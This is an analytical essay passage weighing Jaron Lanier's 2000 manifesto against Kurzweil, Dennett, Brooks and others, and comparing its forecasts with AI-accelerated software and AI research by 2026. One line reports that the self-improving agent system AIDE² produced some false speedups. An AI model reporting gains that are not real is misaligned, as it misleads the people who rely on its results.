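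Dyson was too quick to apply an argument about hardware to code. Von Neumann's method uses many copies of a part and takes the majority result. This works when the copies fail independently, but a thousand copies of a faulty program will all make the same mistake. Still, Dyson was right that faults do not always hold a system back, which undermines Lanier's idea of bad software as insurance.

The writers George Gilder and Richard Vigilante also doubted in 2001 that the dangers Joy described were feasible, though they mainly criticized relinquishment. Kurzweil agreed with their criticism of relinquishment but objected to their doubts about feasibility, much as he had in his answer to Dertouzos.

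### What happened to software

Researchers did find a way to turn computing power into ability without programming each step. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data, and the code that trains them is tiny compared with what they learn. This is close to what Kurzweil meant by self-organizing methods. His plan to model the brain region by region contributed much less, although he had said there were other routes.

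Lanier's claim about layers has held up worst. Lock-in was real, but it was a smaller obstacle than he thought. Large neural networks mostly run on Linux, and training can greatly change what they can do while the operating system stays much the same.

His point about algorithms has held up better. Most language models use a design called the transformer, which in its standard form compares every piece of a text with every other piece, so doubling the length of the text quadruples that part of the work. Companies have needed more hardware and clever engineering to handle this. Software is also still brittle, though in a different way. A language model can usually understand a misspelled request that would have stopped a program in 2000, but it may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, as Kelly and colleagues found with the elementary questions of *Humanity's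 First Exam*.

Software that improves by trial and selection has also become useful. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI teach itself?"), by the Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), describes several systems that repeatedly propose a change, run and test it, and keep it if it works. In one of them, AIDE², an agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and the result beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years.

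That counts against Lanier's remark that such methods had done little for software. But the proposals come from models that learned from human work, so the method differs from the blind evolution he criticized. People also still choose the goals, tests and budgets. The method works best where a computer can score the results, as in mathematics and programming, and even there AIDE² produced some false speedups.

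*Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Claude was writing 80 percent of the production code at Anthropic, the company that makes it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. That is three doublings in roughly three years, counting from the middle of that period, whereas Kurzweil had expected one doubling in six years.

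More code does not necessarily mean better software, and Lanier might have called some of it bloat. Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has considered how far work other than coding limits the gains. If that work takes half of an engineer's time and every piece of code needs as much of it as before, even instant coding can only double output. This applies Lanier's point about uneven scaling to people. Since output rose eightfold, either the other work also got faster or much of the new code needed less of it. Lanier's planet of helpdesks also looks less likely if machines can do much of the maintenance.

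The best evidence on whether AI research is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarizes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

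This result bears directly on Lanier's doubt that computer science would speed up along with computers. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against his argument that some lagging part always holds up the rest. But the estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

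Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would be earlier than Kurzweil's date for human-level software. Lanier's warning about the dinosaurs applies to this extrapolation, because the curve covers a short period and nobody knows where it levels off. But that alone isn't enough reason to dismiss it, since Kurzweil's much longer curves held up fairly well despite the same objection.

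A test by the research group Epoch AI gives Lanier more support. Epoch asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, and their best effort achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain.

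Inventing a new method is the kind of "intellectual achievement" that Lanier said faster hardware would not supply, and the machines mostly failed at it here. However, this result covers a single technique and the models of one moment, and the field is changing quickly. People are also still in charge of most of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to the company's own estimate, which Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. For now, AI research looks most like Lanier's third outcome for nanobots, in which machines do new things but depend on humans, although he did not expect machines to do so much of the programming.

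## Does treating machines as our successors do harm in itself? Lanier on cybernetic totalism

Lanier thought people could do harm by believing that machines were about to succeed them, even if it never happened. He called the outlook behind this belief cybernetic totalism, a set of six linked beliefs that treat information processing as the best account of everything, people included. The last two were the forecasts about Moore's law and the coming upheaval. The first four are more philosophical, and Lanier put them roughly like this:

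1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience does not exist, or does not matter because it is a side effect.
4. Darwin's theory, or something like it, is the best account of all creativity and culture.

Prominent thinkers did hold views like these. Edge's *Rebooting Civilization* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker calling minds "organs of computation" and the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggesting that what we have in our heads is software, like a word processor. Both meant these descriptions as more than metaphors.

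Lanier thought that forecasts like Kurzweil's followed from this picture of the world, and he wondered what Dennett made of them. Dennett replied that expecting physical immortality soon through cell repair was a foolish fantasy, according to a mailing-list post by Du Pasquier (2002), *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*. So a person can apparently accept the philosophy and still reject some of the forecasts.

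### Information as the best account of reality

Lanier took the word "cybernetic" from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who used it for systems that steer themselves by feedback, such as thermostats. Lanier admired Wiener's metaphor and objected only to treating it as the one true description.

Lanier also understood the attraction of cybernetic totalism. People who worked with early computer graphics in the 1970s could feel that they had created every possible image at once, since each was a rearrangement of bits. But he thought this feeling made people careless about particulars. Someone who explains culture by "memes", ideas that spread between minds somewhat like viruses, can lose interest in what any one song or book is like. He called this "campus imperialism", meaning that one academic discipline claims to contain all the others.

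Lanier's main argument against the first belief was that nobody can build the ideal computers described in theory, so people should not assume they understand something just because they can model it on a computer. He also thought that something counts as a computer only within a culture. Martians, for example, might not be able to tell a Macintosh from a space heater.

Neither argument is very strong. A theory can be correct about things nobody can build. A patient Martian would notice that pressing different keys on the Macintosh changes the screen in an orderly way, which doesn't happen with a heater. The Martian still wouldn't know what the patterns on the screen meant to the owner, and Lanier may have needed only that point.

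Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, replied that imagining almost anything as computer code would yield new insights about it. Damien Cave quoted the remark in *Artificial Stupidity*, a Salon article based on an interview with Lanier. Kelly was probably right, but Lanier had already agreed that the metaphor was powerful. He objected to his colleagues confusing a workable perspective with a superior one. The biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that a person can be seen as a gene's way of propagating itself, but the anthropologist Steve Barnett pointed out that a person could just as well be seen as excrement's way of making more excrement.

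### People as patterns, and the Turing test

The totalists, Lanier told The Sun Magazine, believed that the human brain was just a better computer than the ones Apple or Dell sold. Against this second belief he made his most original argument, which concerns the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange written messages with a person and a machine. If the judge cannot tell which is which, we should count the machine as thinking. (Lanier wrote that the machine would achieve the moral status of a person, which goes further than Turing did.)

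Lanier objected that a machine can pass the Turing test either because it has become more like a person or because the person has become less intelligent and less human. The judge's verdict is the same in both cases. He thought people ran small versions of this test every day, whenever they put up with stupid software, and that the machines were passing.

Lanier's first example was credit-scoring software. Americans borrowed money they did not need because they knew that borrowing would raise their scores. In his view, they were making themselves stupid to make the software look smart. They kept trusting it despite a wave of personal bankruptcies at a time of low unemployment.

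The other example was Microsoft Word, which tried to guess what its users wanted to type. Lanier was working on "tele-immersion", a way for people in different places to meet in a computer-generated space, and wanted to shorten the term to "tele-i". He told Cave that Word kept capitalizing the "i". In the manifesto he wrote that no Microsoft engineer he met had managed to turn such features off completely on his computer. He told Cave that he knew how to turn them off but most users didn't.

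The credit example is good, but it may not be about artificial intelligence. People who borrow to improve their score are gaming a crude rule, as people do with tax forms and school exams. They are not mistaking the program for a person, and the lender who relies on the rule is a person too.

The argument also applies only where a person judges the machine. If a question has a definite answer, lower human standards can't explain why a machine gets it right. So Lanier went too far when he wrote that artificial intelligence and the acceptance of badly designed software were, as far as anyone could know, the same thing. But he was right that a conversation is a poor test of machine intelligence. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned users' statements into questions, and some users confided in it as if it understood.

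Kurzweil replied that nobody had passed the Turing test. Lanier had mentioned an annual contest with a cash prize. Kurzweil, who had once sat on its prize committee, pointed out that the contest restricted conversations to particular topics, while Turing had imagined a conversation about anything. This correction is fair, but it doesn't address people who lower themselves to suit a machine.

### Experience and the circle of empathy

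Lanier had argued longest about the third belief. He recalled Dennett telling him that experience was an illusion that arises because one part of a machine has to model the rest. Lanier answered that an illusion is itself an experience. In *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, he had joked that Dennett was "obviously a zombie", a being that behaves like a person but has no inner life. He wrote that only philosophers could give themselves away as zombies, because a zombie differs from a person only in its philosophy.

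The answer works against someone who flatly denies experience. It works less well against Dennett, who accepted that people see colors and feel pain but denied that this involves anything private beyond what the brain does.

Lanier also speculated carelessly about Turing's motives. He suggested that Turing had argued for machine sentience as an escape from the hormone treatment that a court imposed on him for being homosexual. But Turing published his test in 1950, two years before the treatment began.

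Kurzweil agreed with Lanier about the third belief, though people often assume he did not. He wrote that no instrument could detect consciousness unless it had philosophical assumptions built into it, and that a world without anyone to experience it might as well not exist. He and Lanier disagreed about which things could be conscious.

Lanier framed this question in terms of a circle of empathy, the boundary around the beings a person treats as deserving respect and rights. He said that, roughly, liberals want to expand the circle and conservatives want to shrink it. Many of his colleagues thought that computers should one day be included. He compared their efforts to prove that a computer could be conscious to old proofs of God's existence, and expected that a new Kant would eventually show that no such proof was possible, though he didn't have the patience to do it himself.

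Lanier left computers outside the circle. He gave practical, aesthetic and political reasons, but admitted that the decision rested on faith. This was honest, but it meant he could argue only that his colleagues' faith had worse consequences than his, not that they were mistaken about consciousness. He also considered only the harm of including computers. If a computer did have experiences, excluding it could be cruel too, and he gave no reason to think that this mistake would be less serious than wrongly including one.

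Kurzweil liked the phrase but took it to mean the boundary of what a person considers "me", and wrote about how little we identify with our toes. He made a better point when he asked whether Lanier would put neurons inside the circle. Kurzweil wrote that computers could already imitate one neuron, or even a sizable cluster of neurons, in great detail, so it was hard to see where Lanier could draw the line between a brain and a machine.

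This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks brain tissue is special. If engineers replaced a person's neurons one at a time with devices that did the same job, no single replacement would seem to end that person's consciousness. But Lanier had put people inside the circle, not neurons, and Kurzweil had just said that no measurement could settle whether something is conscious. So even a perfect imitation of neurons would not prove that it feels anything. The question does make Lanier's line look arbitrary, as he had more or less admitted.

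The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, called Lanier "a closet Searlean". John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, since a person could follow written rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding Chinese. He thought brains produce consciousness through their biology, and that a computer simulating a brain need not be conscious, just as a computer simulating a storm does not make anything wet.

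Brooks wanted Lanier to give up the idea that people differ from machines "in some fundamental, ineffable way", as Cave quoted him. The criticism is partly fair, because Lanier distinguished people from machines much as Searle did, but without Searle's arguments. But he did so openly, and his complaints about software don't depend on the distinction. Someone who expects conscious machines in a hundred years can still object to a word processor that changes what people write.

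Brooks (2002), in *Flesh and Machines*, wrote that visitors off the street reacted to Kismet, a robot with an expressive face, more as people react to a dog than to an object. He also wrote that he believed his own children were machines but did not treat them that way, and compared himself to a religious scientist with two inconsistent sets of beliefs. This is some evidence against Lanier, since Brooks kept his children inside the circle of empathy while believing they were machines. It also fits Lanier's view that people don't decide where to draw the circle by theory alone.

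### Darwin as the account of all creativity

The fourth belief gave the forecasters another way for intelligent software to arise if people couldn't write it, since evolution was the closest thing anyone had to a recipe for creativity. The American Prospect made a similar point in an essay that drew on Lanier's, arguing that Darwinism gave the totalists a link between nature and technology and a sense that history was building toward a great event.

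Lanier accepted that evolution had produced people but doubted that the same process explained how they think. Some theorists held that the brain generates ideas at random and keeps the best. Lanier thought that reasoning might have evolved yet work in some way that nobody had yet described. He again cited the wheel as evidence, since people had managed to invent it.

Kurzweil replied that wheel-like structures exist at the scale of proteins, that wheels are not much use without roads, and that evolution had in any case produced a species that made wheels. The first two points are good, but the last assumes what Lanier was questioning, because it counts everything people invent as the work of evolution.

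Lanier also complained that Darwinian explanations of human life are nearly always stories, and that a clever person can tell one to support almost any conclusion. He mentioned two evolutionary psychologists who explained disagreement with their theory as a display of altruism that helps attract mates. He wrote that, by that logic, evolutionary psychologists should soon breed themselves out of the population.

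His most relevant point here is about the idea of a successor. The computer scientist Danny Hillis thought that people had more of some quality, perhaps complexity, than single cells did, and that later creatures might have more still. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that evolution tended only toward variety, and Lanier leaned toward Gould's view. But even if Hillis was right, people would have to judge whether a new machine was more evolved than they were, and Lanier thought them hopeless at judging nonhuman minds. He cited dog shows as evidence. His objection is strong against claims that machines are wiser or more conscious than people, but weaker against claims that they are better at chess.

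### Bad design and missing responsibility

Lanier gave two main reasons why the belief did harm even if it was false. The first was that it excused bad software. People who expected computers to become intelligent accepted obvious faults in current software for the sake of a future that might never come. Programmers also added features to make software seem independent, whether or not those features helped anyone. He told Cave that they were sacrificing users to a fantasy "that the computers are turning into creatures". He wanted a Hippocratic oath for programmers that would put the individual user first. Joy had also wanted a Hippocratic oath, but for scientists, to keep them away from dangerous research.

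In December 2001 Lanier added that computer scientists were flattered to have their work treated as the central metaphor for everything, and that overusing the metaphor was harming the design of computer systems. Dossy (2001), who quoted him in the mailing-list message *Re: Fwd: Lanier essay of 2001.12.04*, offered the more innocent explanation that computer models may resemble human processes simply because people build computers to help people.

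Lanier's evidence was thin. Almost everyone he asked hated Word's guesses, but he did not show that Microsoft added them because of a philosophy. The company may just have thought they would sell. Kurzweil made a similar point about slow programs, which he blamed on users who kept asking for more functions. Even so, a designer who thinks of a program as a colleague will probably make different choices from one who thinks of it as a tool.

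Lanier's second reason was that talk of independent machines hides the people responsible. "There is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility," he wrote. If a lender refuses a loan and blames the program, people still chose the program and decided to follow it. He called treating technology as autonomous a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who believe nobody is in control stop trying to control it. This argument is close to Brown and Duguid's complaint about technological determinism.

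The sentence is too strong as a general claim, though. An engineer can be fully responsible for a machine that then does something the engineer did not foresee and can't stop. Lanier was right that people would still be to blame, but Joy feared the damage, which would be the same whoever was to blame.

The philosopher and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord also thought the danger came from people. He argued that Joy's reasoning about robots fails, so it doesn't show that the future will be dark, though it might be. He thought we should fear what some of us may do with robots. Joy could have accepted much of this, since half of his warning concerned malicious people with powerful tools.

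Lanier worried that totalism might become at least as influential as the ideas of Freud or Marx, because programmers could build it into the software that runs everyday life. He wrote that the ideology could then make millions of people suffer. Cave reported him as claiming that research on thinking machines would cause this suffering, which is a different and much less plausible claim.

McCarty quotes Dennett as asking whether Lanier was warning that the totalists' dream was impossible, or that we must not follow them because they might succeed. Dennett had noticed the same tension in Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He suggested a middle reading, in which the totalists are wrong but people who take them seriously will end up building something else, which is evil.

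This is the best reading of the manifesto, and it removes the apparent contradiction. The credit program is a small example, since people rearrange their lives around it even though it is not an intelligent machine. Dennett did not think much of how Lanier had made the case. He told him to "grow up and do some real criticism", according to Du Pasquier. He also warned that Lanier, like Weizenbaum, would attract admirers who disliked computers and understood almost nothing about them. The warning was sensible, but Dennett's question helped Lanier more than it hurt him.

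### Would only the rich live longer?

In Lanier's own version of what he called "the Terror," the very rich might buy something close to immortality while everyone else went on dying. He reasoned that computers were making capitalism more efficient, so people could build fortunes in months that had once taken decades and still have a lifetime to get richer. Meanwhile, bad software would keep biotechnology expensive. The rich might also have their children genetically altered to be cleverer and happier, or to feel empathy only for people like themselves. By the middle of the century, the two groups might not recognize each other as the same species.

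He did not think cheap immortality would be better, because the planet would run out of room and Joy's designer plague would become cheap too. So the bad software that protected humanity would also divide it. He told Cave that he was an optimist and believed people could avoid this outcome.

Kurzweil replied that the rich had always had opportunities that others lacked, and that these technologies would soon be almost free. He cited the web, which already offered a vast amount of good information at no cost. But medical treatments need trials, factories and doctors, so they can't be reproduced for almost nothing the way a web page can. Kurzweil also assumed that all costs would fall, whereas Lanier had argued that software costs would not.

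The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen from roughly $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000, a drop of the kind Kurzweil expected. No treatment yet offers anything like immortality, but several gene therapies have list prices above $2 million for a single treatment. Small numbers of patients, costly trials and what insurers will pay explain these prices more than bad software does, so Lanier may have been right to worry about access, but for the wrong reason.

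### Lanier's later views

Lanier called his essay half a manifesto because the other half would have praised the culture ordinary people were making with computers. In 2000 his examples included the music-sharing service Napster and open-source software. He later became much less fond of free culture. Edge's *Q & A With Jaron Lanier* (2006) describes the stir over "Digital Maoism", his essay attacking the faith that an online crowd is wiser than its members.

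*You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) extended Lanier's earlier argument to social media. In the web's first years, people had made their own home pages and filled them with poems, theories and pictures of their cats. According to the Los Angeles Times's summary of his case, businesses then turned this voluntary work into a commodity, in a way that reflected the totalists' view of people and computers. He repeated that people degrade themselves to make machines seem smart, and gave the new example of users squeezing their personalities into the boxes on a profile page. He also argued that free copying had left many musicians unable to earn a living, although he had earlier praised Napster.

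In 2023 Lanier, by then working at Microsoft, published an essay in The New Yorker called "There Is No A.I." He accepted that the new language models were useful but argued that people should think of them as tools, not creatures. He described them as a form of collaboration among the people whose writing and pictures they were trained on. He proposed "data dignity", under which a system would trace the people who contributed most to a particular result so that they could be credited and perhaps paid.

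By 2023 Lanier had changed his mind about software, though not about responsibility. In 2000 he thought that the pursuit of artificial intelligence made programs worse. In 2023 he hoped that the new models would make programs less brittle, so that people would no longer have to adapt to computers. His description of a model as a collaboration correctly explains where its abilities come from, but it is less helpful for predicting what a model will do when it works for hours without supervision.

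In 2025 he wrote in the same magazine about chatbots as romantic partners, and his main concern was still what such machines would do to the people who used them.
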